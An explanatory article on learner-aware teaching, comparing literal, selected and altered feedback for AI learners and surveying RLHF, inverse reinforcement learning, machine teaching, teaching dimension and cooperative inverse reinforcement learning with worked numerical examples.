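# Learner-aware teaching: should people fit their feedback to the AI that learns from it?

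## Reporting values and teaching a learner

Learner-aware teaching is the practice of choosing feedback for an AI system according to how that particular system will learn from it. The feedback can be ratings, comparisons or corrections of the system's outputs, or demonstrations of what the person wants. Most methods for learning from this feedback assume that it reports the person's values, so that someone who prefers the first of two answers simply says so. A rival view treats the person as a teacher, who should give whatever feedback will lead this learner to the right behaviour. The two views call for different feedback when the learner responds to feedback in unusual ways, because an inaccurate report can then produce the right behaviour where an accurate one would not.

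The phrase comes from *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019), in which Tschiatschek and colleagues studied demonstrations for a learner with its own preferences and constraints. The question applies more widely, wherever a *teacher*, the person or group who gives feedback, tries to change the behaviour of a *learner*, the AI system. An outcome's *true value* is how good it is by the teacher's own standard, whatever the teacher reports.

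### From feedback to training signal

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a number to each state or action. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries different actions and adjusts its behavior to get higher numbers. For a video game, a programmer can use the score as the reward. Nobody knows how to write a reward function for "be helpful" or "tidy the room without breaking anything", so researchers estimate one from what people do and say.

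Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed interpreting many kinds of feedback in the same way, as a choice from a set of options. The person may never have seen the options listed, but each one corresponds to something the robot could do. The learner assumes that the person chose fairly well, meaning that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. It then infers which reward functions would make the observed choice likely.

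In their example, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. The unknown reward function has three weights, one for avoiding the rug, one for keeping it clean and one for reaching the goal. Suppose a person compares two paths and prefers the one around the rug. The learner rules out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good, but learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. A demonstration of the same path is more informative. The person could have shown any path, including ones that never reach the goal or that graze the rug and dirty it, so the learner can also rule out reward functions on which the goal is bad or dirt is good. To give a correction, the person pushes the robot while it is moving. The learner works out how the push changes the rest of the path and takes the new path to be better than the paths other pushes would have produced. All of these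 paths still end at the goal, so the learner can't infer the goal's value from the correction.

Ratings attach a score to a single output. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits them into the same scheme as a choice of one number from an interval. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a simple way of turning them into comparisons: take the highest-rated answer to a question and pair it with a lower-rated one picked at random. Developers of language models mostly train on comparisons, and the usual model of a comparison is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item *i* a score $r_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* at

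$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the scores, developers convert a language model into a *reward model*, which outputs one number for each answer, and train it to minimize $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. This quantity is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

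Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. In Lambert's basic recipe, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When several annotators (the workers who compare answers) judge the same answers, developers must also pool their verdicts, for instance by majority. Coyne (2026) treats this pooling as a separate step in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, alongside newer methods that reward answers a program can check.

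Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of recovering a reward function from behaviour that is already optimal for it, as posed in Ng and Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a self-driving car. The algorithm uses records of human driving to estimate how much weight the drivers gave to various features of a drive. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then find a way of driving that scores well under those weights. IRL has a similar aim to reward modelling in RLHF, though researchers mostly treat the two as separate fields.

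Neither method determines a unique reward function from the data. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every demonstration. The reward function the learner ends up with therefore also depends on its *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. People have such tendencies too. Suppose two new kitchen helpers watch the cook salt the soup three evenings in a row, each time in the big pot. One concludes that soup needs salt, and the other that whatever is in the big pot needs salt. Both conclusions fit what they saw, but if the big pot later holds stewed pears, only the second helper will think they need salt.

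### A learner that halves B

Suppose three options, A, B and C, have true values of 6, 10 and 15. A learner must choose once between A and B and once between B and C. All it knows about the options is the numbers the teacher sends. It halves any number it receives for B, then picks the option with the larger number. Halving is a crude stand-in for an inductive bias, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.

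A truthful teacher sends 6, 10 and 15 for A, B and C, but the learner acts on 6, 5 and 15. It correctly chooses C over B, but it also chooses A over B and gets 6 when it could have had 10. The difference of 4 is its *regret*, the true value of the best available choice minus the true value of the learner's choice.

Now suppose the teacher reports 20 for B. The learner halves the 20, acts on 6, 10 and 15, and makes the right choice both times. B is still worth 10, and the teacher still thinks so, but this learner needed a false report to arrive at that number.

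A learner without the quirk would take the 20 at face value and act on 6, 20 and 15. It would still correctly choose B over A, but it would also choose B over C and lose 5.

| Learner | Number sent for B | Number it acts on | A or B? | B or C? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves B | 10 | 5 | A | C | 4 |
| Halves B | 20 | 10 | B | C | 0 |
| No bias | 10 | 10 | B | C | 0 |
| No bias | 20 | 20 | B | B | 5 |

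So the report that avoids a loss of 4 with one learner causes a loss of 5 with the other, and the teacher may need to know which learner she has. With these numbers, though, a teacher who is unsure can send 14, because the halving learner makes both choices correctly for any report between 12 and 30, and the unbiased learner does so for any report between 6 and 15. This compromise is fragile. If a fourth option worth 8 were added, the halving learner would act on a value of 7 for B and wrongly prefer the new option. And if the biased learner cut B to a third instead of a half, it would need a report above 18, and no single report would work for both, because the unbiased learner needs one below 15.

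### Three ways to fit the feedback

The truthful teacher in the example gave *literal feedback*, which reports or acts on true values without regard to how the learner will use it. *Pedagogic feedback* is chosen for what the learner will conclude from it. Sending 20 is an example of *altered feedback*, a kind of pedagogic feedback in which the signal itself departs from the teacher's true values or best behaviour. It may not be the best way to deal with a learner that halves B.

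Suppose the quirk affects only numbers. The teacher can then leave the numbers out and send two comparisons, that B is better than A and that C is better than B. Both are true, and either learner can use them to rank all three options correctly. In *selected feedback* like this, every signal is true, and the teacher fits only the choice of signals to the learner. Much of the theory of teaching machines is about this kind of selection, including the search for teaching sets, which are sets of examples that lead a given kind of learner to the intended conclusion.

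Choosing which data to show a learner can be manipulative even when all of the data is true. *Teaching to Learn* (2020) considers a learner whose biases are wrong for the task and cannot change. The teacher may have to hide some of the data because the learner would reach a worse conclusion from all of it than from a part. *Teaching to Learn* concedes that this is close to data poisoning (corrupting a learner's training data on purpose) and can look patronising and manipulative. For learners whose biases can change, it proposes teaching better biases first and the subject afterwards. In the example, that would mean correcting the halving and then reporting 10.

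A teacher can also *change the context* in which she gives the signal. Suppose the learner marks B down only because it has always met B in a dark room. The teacher can turn on the light and report 10. Similar methods exist in robotics. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) says that earlier methods of learning from corrections all took the feedback to be a displacement of the robot, and it adds the option of moving things in the scene instead. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) have the teacher pick the environments first and then the demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or emergency stops to give in each. They combine a change of context with selection in this way because even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous. If the quickest route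 through a building is also the safest, no number of demonstrations there will show whether the teacher cares about speed or safety, but demonstrations in a second building might. For a language model, the context can be the instructions that accompany an example during training.

### Record or instrument

People who think of feedback as an honest record of values would say the teacher should have sent 10, not 20. Any competent learner can use a record of 6, 10 and 15, including one that nobody has built yet. Ng and Russell made much the same point about reward functions, calling them "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient). Feedback also gets reused. Lambert mentions that UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, was arguably still the best available for open models a year after its breakthrough. Anyone who finds 6, 20 and 15 in an old file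 will wrongly conclude that B is the best option, and any model they train on it will learn to rank B first. Most people also know what they want far better than they know how a neural network changes in training, so it seems reasonable to have them report what they want and leave the halving to the engineers.

Feedback can only record a value that the annotator has, however. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF assumes that each annotator has a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that pooling the verdicts recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. They think this is often roughly right when one answer is clearly better. On contested matters they expect many annotators to make up a view on the spot, or to have none, and two annotators may mean different things by "helpful". In their experiments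 on two RLHF datasets, leaving out the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The figures show how much the result depends on whose answers are counted, but not that the remaining answers are closer to anybody's values. This problem is still no reason to send 20, because a teacher has to know that B is worth 10 before doubling it.

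Literal feedback may also be harder to give than it sounds. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) points out that standard RLHF assumes people judge only what actually happened. The same paper finds that RLHF works better when people's beliefs about what the agent can do are closer to the truth. This suggests that those beliefs affect their judgments, so people probably fit their feedback to the learner to some extent, whether or not they intend to.

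Those who see feedback as an instrument judge it by the learner it produces, and by that test 20 is the right number for the halving learner. Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the most thorough defence of this view of reward. Turner argues that a reward mechanically changes the network, making some kinds of action more likely in some kinds of situation, whereas researchers commonly treat it as a statement of how good an outcome is. Rewarding a robot for putting away trash strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise and pick up the trash. On this view, the designer should ask which computations a schedule of rewards will build, and need not ask whether the numbers are accurate. Turner limits the argument to one family of reinforcement learning algorithms, which includes the methods commonly used for RLHF. The argument also doesn't imply that inaccurate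 numbers are better, only that rewards shouldn't be judged by their accuracy.

The obvious drawback of the instrument view is that the teacher needs a *learner model*, a set of beliefs about how the learner turns feedback into behaviour. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, hold that successful teaching always requires some such assumption. The truthful teacher also assumed that the learner would take her numbers at face value, and she lost 4 as a result. But her assumption is at least the same for every learner, and it doesn't go out of date. In the online form of reward learning described in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people keep labelling the learner's latest attempts while it trains. A teacher who doubles B because the learner halves it has to notice when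 the learner stops halving it.

It also matters whose values the feedback expresses. Coyne distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' judgment to new cases, annotators who supply evidence about facts, and annotators who have authority to decide because they represent the public. Designers can change the feedback as they please if annotators merely stand in for them, but if annotators have authority, changing it looks much like altering votes after the ballot has closed, even when the aim is to give the voters what they voted for.

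Part of the disagreement goes away once one asks what the algorithm does with the feedback. IRL and reward modelling treat it as evidence about what people value, so false feedback leads to a false estimate unless a later step corrects it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses a reward only to adjust the network. RLHF contains both steps. Developers could therefore keep people's comparisons strictly literal and still adjust the reward that the language model receives, so that the 10 stays on record and the learner gets the 20. They already fit the first step to the learner to some extent by choosing which answers people compare. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, because different models write in different ways. People can judge every pair in such a dataset honestly, even though the developers chose the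 pairs to suit one learner.

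## Choosing the most informative true signals

In the example of the learner that halves B, two true comparisons replaced three numbers. A teacher can find such a shortcut by looking when there are only three options, but she needs a method when there are thousands of possible examples. Machine teaching is the field that studies such methods. *Machine Teaching* (Zhu, 2015) describes the problem as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and a given target. This is the reverse of learning, because the teacher starts with the conclusion she wants and looks for the data that will produce it with the least effort.

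### Two examples instead of a thousand

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within about 0.001. Everything at or above the cut-off is positive, and everything below it is negative. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of finding it.

If the learner receives labels for *n* random points, neighbouring points lie about 1/*n* apart, and the cut-off could be anywhere between the highest negative point and the lowest positive one. Getting the error down to ε therefore takes about 1/ε labels, or 1,000 here. A learner that picks its own points can use binary search instead. It asks about 0.5, finds out which half contains the cut-off, asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each answer halves the range that could contain the cut-off, so the learner needs about log₂(1/ε) questions, or 10 here.

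A teacher who knows the cut-off θ* needs only two examples, however small ε is. *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021) places a negative example at θ* − ε/2 and a positive one at θ* + ε/2. If the cut-off is 0.3 and ε is 0.001, the teacher labels 0.2995 negative and 0.3005 positive.

Both labels are true, and they work on every learner that fits its data, because any cut-off that agrees with them lies between 0.2995 and 0.3005. The learner might settle on the lowest value in that range or the highest, and the teacher doesn't need to know which. (The learner that halves B is not of this kind, since it doesn't fit the numbers it receives.)

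The teacher can use fewer examples only because she already knows the answer. She still needs some examples because, as Zhu and colleagues argue, knowing something is different from being able to convey it. A geologist can sort rocks correctly but can't transfer that ability directly to a student, so she picks rocks to show. Similarly, someone who wants to extract information from web pages may know exactly what she is looking for, and recognise good examples of it, without being able to write a rule that a machine can use.

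Such a small teaching set is fragile, though. If the teacher mislabels 0.2995 as positive, the learner will put the cut-off somewhere below that, perhaps at 0.1. One wrong label among 1,000 random ones would hardly move the cut-off if the learner tolerates occasional inconsistencies.

### How hard a rule is to teach

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, used the size of the smallest teaching set as a measure of difficulty. Their learner has to identify one rule from a known class *C*. Each rule sorts every possible instance into positive or negative. A set of labelled examples *T* teaches the rule *c* if *c* is the only rule in the class that agrees with all of *T*. The *teaching dimension* of the class is the number of examples that its hardest rule needs when the teacher chooses as well as possible:

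$$\mathrm{TD}(C) = \max_{c \in C} \; \min_{T \text{ teaches } c} |T|.$$

Under this definition, the learner must find exactly the right rule. No finite set of examples can pin down a cut-off on a continuous line, but if the learner considers only the cut-offs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, the teaching dimension is 2. For rectangles on a grid of points, it is 6. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples and one negative example just outside each of the four sides. In *d* dimensions the same method takes 2 + 2*d* examples, and Goldman and Kearns prove that no smaller set is enough.

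Some classes of rules look simple but are very hard to teach. One of their classes contains a rule that accepts everything and, for each instance, a rule that rejects only that instance. Suppose a cook knows that a guest is allergic to at most one of 50 foods. If the guest is allergic to walnuts, one example is enough to teach the cook this. If the guest has no allergy, the teacher has to go through all 50 foods, because each food the guest can eat rules out only one allergy. The teaching dimension is therefore 50, since it measures the worst case, even though every other rule in the class takes only one example. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) instead uses an average over the rules, which is just under 2 here.

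A cook who assumed that guests have no allergies until told otherwise would need no examples to learn about a guest without one. But the teacher can rely on this only if she knows that the cook makes that assumption, so a model of the learner starts to be useful here. Learners that know they are being taught can learn from fewer examples for similar reasons.

Goldman and Kearns deliberately excluded such shortcuts. If a teaching set had to work on only one learner, the teacher and the learner could agree beforehand that showing the seventh food means the seventh rule, whatever the food's label, and a single example could teach any rule. To prevent this, which they call collusion, they require the teaching set to work on every learner that fits its data.

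They also showed that finding the smallest teaching set is the same problem as *set cover*. Each example covers the wrong rules it contradicts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together cover every wrong rule. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast method that always finds the smallest set is unlikely to exist. But a greedy teacher, who keeps picking the example that eliminates the most remaining wrong rules, finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the smallest.

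### A problem inside a problem

Zhu's formulation drops the demand for an exact match and lets examples differ in cost. Zhu and colleagues write it as

$$\min_{D,\,\hat\theta}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat\theta = \text{MachineLearning}(D).$$

Here *D* is the data the teacher sends and θ̂ is what the learner learns from it. The risk measures how dissatisfied the teacher is with θ̂, and η sets how much weight she gives to the cost of teaching. She can also limit the risk and minimize the cost, or limit the cost and minimize the risk. Teaching dimension is the special case in which every example has the same cost and the risk is infinite unless θ̂ matches the target exactly.

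The constraint on the right is the learner's own problem, usually a search for the parameters that best fit *D*. The teacher's problem contains the learner's, so she needs to know the learning algorithm to solve it. If she doesn't, she can still give the learner data, check the result and try again, but this is slower.

One of their examples looks a lot like the learner that halves B. A learner has to find the slope of a line through the origin, and the true slope is 1. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gets this right from one true point, such as *x* = 1, *y* = 1. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ that pulls the estimate towards zero, and from a single point it concludes

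$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2+\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, the true point (1, 1) gives a slope of one half. Zhu and colleagues correct for this by moving the point off the line to (1, 2), which gives a slope of 1. They call a teacher who does this "lying" because the example is false.

An honest teacher can also choose a true point further from the origin, where, by the same formula, the penalty matters less. The point (10, 10) gives a slope of 100/101, or 0.99. It also protects her if she has misjudged the learner, because the slope is still 0.98 with λ = 2 and exactly 1 with no penalty. The false point (1, 2) would give slopes of two thirds and 2 in those cases. Choosing the true point makes the slope one per cent less accurate here but much less sensitive to mistakes about the learner, provided that the teacher has a point that far out.

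### From labels to rewards

Brown and Niekum (2018) applied this approach to demonstrations in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner uses IRL, and they assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where $\phi(s)$ lists the features of a state and $w$ holds their weights. The teacher knows the true weights $w^*$ and acts optimally for them.

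Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the learner doesn't have to find *w\** itself, only weights under which the teacher's policy (its rule for choosing actions) is optimal. The *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy is the set of all such weights for that policy. If the learner learns any weights in the class of the teacher's policy, its regret is zero. The one exception, again, is a reward that is the same everywhere.

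To work out the class, let $\mu(s,a)$ be the total of each feature that the learner can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the policy afterwards, with later steps counting for less. The value of the action is then $w \cdot \mu(s,a)$. If the teacher takes *a* where she could have taken *b*, then *a* must be at least as good:

$$w \cdot \big(\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)\big) \ge 0.$$

With two features, every possible *w* is a point in a plane. For each state and action, the inequality limits *w* to one side of a straight line through the origin, a region called a *half-space*. The behavioural equivalence class is the overlap of all these half-spaces, a wedge with its tip at the origin.

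Brown and Niekum work this out for a grid two cells high and three wide. The goal is the top left cell, the cell to its right is grey and the other four are white. The teacher avoids the grey cell even from the top right corner, where the detour takes four moves and the direct route takes two. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, removing the redundant constraints leaves two inequalities. The white weight must be zero or less, and the grey weight must be at most 2.539 times the white one. For example, if white cells have a weight of -1, the grey cell must have a weight of -2.539 or lower for the detour to be worthwhile.

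A demonstration from the top right corner conveys all of this. The two routes from the bottom right corner are equally long, so a teacher who stays on white there shows only that grey is no better than white. Both demonstrations are true and optimal, but a learner that sees only the second might still believe that the two colours are equally good, and so cut through the grey cell when it starts from the top right.

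### Covering the constraints

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, had already built a method for picking such demonstrations. They measured the learner's uncertainty by the volume of weights still consistent with the demonstrations so far, which they estimated by drawing random weights and counting how many satisfied all the inequalities. Their algorithm then added whichever demonstration shrank that volume most. It favoured starting points where two routes were almost equally good, because the teacher's choice there reveals how she weighs one feature against another. To do as well, a learner that saw randomly chosen optimal demonstrations needed about 16 times as many on two of their four navigation tasks and about 8 times as many on the other two.

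Volume can be a poor measure of how much is left to teach. If two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both, the resulting inequalities require each to be at least as good as the other, so only weights that make them exactly equal remain. Those weights form a flat sheet with no volume, so the algorithm treats teaching as complete, even though the sheet may contain very different reward functions.

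Brown and Niekum avoid volumes by treating the problem as set cover. The things to cover are now the inequalities that bound the behavioural equivalence class. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the teacher's optimal policy from *w\**, along with the expected feature totals for each action in each state.
2. Write down all the inequalities that define the behavioural equivalence class.
3. Delete every inequality that the others already imply. Linear programming, a standard way of optimising under linear constraints, can check this quickly.
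4. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting state and record which of the remaining inequalities each one supplies.
5. Pick the demonstration that supplies the most missing inequalities, and repeat until none is missing.

The method is fast because it never has to run the learner. In a test on 20 random nine-by-nine grids with eight features, each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

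| Method | Demonstrations | Average loss of value | Wrong actions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 s |
| Random choice | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | none |

The volume method stopped too early and taught worse than random selection, which used twice as many demonstrations. Comparing set cover with random selection is a fairer test of careful choice, because the two used about the same number. Wrong actions fell from 10.1% under random selection to 0.7% under set cover, although the mistakes under random selection did little harm, with an average loss of only 0.015. Step 3 was also useful, because without it the algorithm picked almost 67 demonstrations on average with no meaningful improvement.

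A learner that asks good questions can sometimes do nearly as well as one whose teacher chooses the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum compared the two in 100 random ten-by-ten grids, where the questioning learners chose where to request a demonstration. Learners that asked where they were most unsure what to do ended up no better than those that asked at random, but learners that asked where their best guess risked the greatest loss did nearly as well as those with a teacher. The teacher's advantage over a questioning learner can therefore be much smaller than in the cut-off example, where it was 2 against 10.

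### Which feedback, and in which environment

Larian and colleagues extended the method to comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. If the person never makes a mistake, each of these gives one inequality of the same form as those from demonstrations, requiring the feature totals of one path to score at least as well as those of another. A demonstration gives many such inequalities, because the action chosen at each step must score at least as well as every alternative.

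They measured the difference on one small grid, using 1 to 20 pieces of feedback and 100 random draws for each number. Demonstrations always left the smallest set of possible weights, and just one narrowed it to a thin wedge. Comparisons left a much larger set at first but nearly matched demonstrations at 15 to 20 pieces. The gains from corrections and emergency stops levelled off early because new ones mostly repeated the same few inequalities. A demonstration and a comparison each count as one piece of feedback, which favours demonstrations if a person needs a minute to give a demonstration and five seconds to make a comparison.

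With unlimited feedback, the order changes and comparisons leave the least ambiguity. A demonstration shows only that the best path beats the others from the same start, while comparisons can rank any two paths, including two bad ones. The proof assumes that at least one of these rankings doesn't already follow from the demonstrations, which seems a mild condition. The extra precision doesn't help in the environment where the teaching took place, because a full set of demonstrations already gives zero regret there. It matters when the learner moves to a new environment where the best available paths are ones that were worse than the best in the old environment.

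More data from one environment can't always prepare the learner for such a move, as with the building whose quickest route was also its safest. The proof uses a direction in which the weights can shift without changing any comparison available in the first environment. In a building without puddles, for instance, the weight on puddles can shift freely. If a second environment has paths that differ along that direction, a large enough shift will reverse one of its rankings. Larian and colleagues also drew 200 random layouts of a six-cell grid and found that the set of possible weights varied a lot in size, even when they included all optimal demonstrations.

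The method of picking environments first and feedback second applies set cover at both stages. The algorithm lists every distinct inequality that any training environment can supply. It greedily adds environments until together they can supply the whole list, then adds feedback from those environments until the feedback covers the list.

They tested this in two kinds of grid world, one of them with lava to avoid. Each had 50 environments that shared one true reward function, and the teacher never used 10 of them. A baseline drew the same amount of feedback at random from all the training environments. On the unseen environments, the two-stage method reached zero regret in the plain grids with every type of feedback and came close to zero in the lava grids. The baseline left some regret in every case. Emergency stops remained the weakest type of feedback. In a set of lava grids mapped individually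 in the appendix, they left an average regret of 0.188, while the other three types left none.

The result supports careful choice overall, but it is weaker evidence for choosing environments carefully. The random baseline used slightly more environments than the two-stage method (5.2 against 4.3 for demonstrations in the plain grids), so it didn't fail for lack of variety. It may have lost mainly because each piece of feedback was uninformative. A baseline that chose environments at random but feedback carefully would have separated the two effects.

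The lava grids also show that the best type of feedback depends on how the teacher uses it. When feedback is chosen at random, emergency stops work better than comparisons, because people hit the button just before the robot enters the lava, while two random paths rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

### What the teacher and learner must be like

All of these methods assume that the teacher knows the target. The set-cover algorithm first computes the optimal policy from *w\**, and anyone who could write down *w\** could give it to the learner directly. A human teacher would therefore find the algorithm more useful for advice than to run. Zhu and colleagues note that a machine can work out what a good teaching set looks like without being given the target. It could advise a person teaching a cut-off of 0.3 to show a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31. For demonstrations,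 the equivalent advice is to start where the alternatives are nearly as good. Larian and colleagues also require the teacher to know how every training environment works. They expect the lessons to carry over to unseen environments because these come from the same distribution.

The learner must also have a known form. It must use the same features as the teacher and keep exactly those weights that satisfy the inequalities. Brown and Niekum prove that three common IRL methods do this, as long as the learner assumes the demonstrations are free of errors. A learner that allows for human error, as most reward learning does, treats each demonstration as evidence and becomes more confident when it sees the same choice again. Some of the repetition that set cover discards as redundant would therefore be useful to that learner. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback to future work. Neural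 reward models fit these assumptions even less well, because they form their own features during training, so a teacher can't list beforehand which inequalities a comparison will impose.

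## When teacher and learner reason about each other

The learners in the previous section kept whatever rules fitted the data, without taking into account why the teacher chose it. A learner that does take this into account can infer more from the same examples, and a teacher who knows this can send fewer of them. Similarly, a cook who expects guests to mention any allergies can treat a guest's silence as evidence that he has none.

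### Why did she show me that?

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the two sides with one equation each. The teacher has a rule *h* in mind and picks data *d* with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}.$$

She therefore favours examples that will make the learner believe the rule. The exponent α sets how strongly she does so. At zero she picks at random among the true examples, and at very high values she picks only the best ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so she is twice as likely to choose an example that would make the learner twice as confident. They think a teacher who favours the best examples, but doesn't always pick them, does better when she is slightly wrong about the learner.

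The learner assumes that the teacher chooses in this way and applies Bayes' rule, where *P*(*h*) is how plausible it found the rule beforehand:

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

Each equation depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a learner that takes examples at face value and work out how a teacher would teach it. The next step is to work out what a learner that expects this teacher would conclude, then how a teacher would teach that learner, and so on until the numbers stop changing.

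Suppose a woman shows a robot which plants to water by watering one herself. Before she does, the robot thinks she wants either just the roses or all the plants watered, and considers the two equally likely. If she waters a fern, she must want all the plants watered. Watering a rose fits both possibilities, so a robot that takes the example at face value still gives each a probability of 1/2.

If she wants everything watered, the robot will give the right rule a probability of 1 after seeing a fern and 1/2 after seeing a rose, so she shows the fern with probability 2/3 and the rose with probability 1/3. If she wants only the roses watered, she has to show a rose. A robot that accounts for this will infer that a rose is three times as likely from someone who wants only roses watered, and will give that rule a probability of 3/4. Showing a rose now leaves "everything" with a probability of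 only 1/4, so a teacher who wants everything watered shows one only 1/5 of the time.

| Round | Robot's belief in "only roses" after seeing a rose | Chance that a teacher who wants everything watered shows a fern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Yang and colleagues give the formula for every round of a two-by-two case like this one. The probability that the robot assigns to the correct rule, averaged over both rules, rises from 0.67 in the first round towards 1. In the end the robot takes a rose to mean "only roses", although a rose literally fits both rules. Yang and colleagues point out that machine teaching runs only the first step of this process, since its teacher picks the best data for a learner that doesn't reason about how the teacher picked it.

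Yang and colleagues prove that, with as many examples as rules, this process ends in perfect understanding only if there is exactly one way to pair every rule with a different example that fits it. Here the fern fits only "everything", which leaves the rose for "only roses". If the woman could reach only two rose bushes, both bushes would fit both rules, and the robot couldn't work out by reasoning which rule she meant. She and the robot could agree beforehand that the left bush means "everything", but that is the collusion Goldman and Kearns ruled out. Pedagogical inference needs no private code, because it builds on what the examples literally show, but both sides need the same starting point. Shafto and colleagues note that their equations usually have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one the teacher and learner reach.

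A learner can need far fewer examples if it expects the teacher to help. By Goldman and Kearns's count, a learner needs six examples to be certain of a rectangle. A learner that expects help can make a good guess from two points inside the rectangle, because a helpful teacher would have put them in opposite corners.

People do seem to reason like this when they learn. In one of Shafto and colleagues' experiments, participants saw two points from inside a hidden rectangle and drew the rectangle they thought it was. When they believed a teacher had chosen the points, they tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners. People who had picked their own points didn't, but the two groups saw different points, which may explain the difference. A second experiment avoided this problem. Eighty-four people saw three lines from an unfamiliar category and judged whether lines of other lengths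 belonged to it. Half were told that a teacher had chosen the three lines and half that they were a random sample, regardless of how the lines had actually been chosen. Those who believed a teacher had chosen them accepted a narrower range of lengths, which makes sense if a teacher would have shown them the shortest and longest lines in the category.

A machine can make the same assumption. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) collected examples that people chose for teaching regular expressions, patterns for matching text. The examples came in clusters, and each made sense in light of its neighbours. Most learning algorithms would miss this because they treat examples as independent draws. As a proof of concept, the paper added pedagogical reasoning to an existing algorithm.

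### Paperclips and staples

In these models the teacher wants only to be understood, and every example is equally easy to show. A person who works alongside a robot also cares about the work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and sees everything the human does. Both earn more if the robot finds out what the human wants, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being told to.

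The game differs from ordinary IRL in two ways. An IRL robot might adopt the reward function it infers as its own, so after watching someone make coffee every morning it would try to get coffee for itself, whereas in the game its goal is for the human to have coffee. IRL also assumes that the human acts as if nobody were watching, which rules out most of what people do when they teach. For example, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible won't show the robot where the spare beans are.

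Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that people don't always teach best by acting as they would alone. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the human knows. The robot starts by treating every value of θ as equally likely.

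Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly better. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, which are worth 1.02, rather than one of each, which is worth 1. From that choice, a robot that expects her to ignore it can conclude only that θ is below 0.5. It does best by acting on the average of the values it still considers possible, which is 0.25. At that value, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each.

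| Human makes | Robot makes | Reward from her items | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. This is altered feedback, which Brown and Niekum's algorithm cannot produce because it selects only optimal demonstrations.

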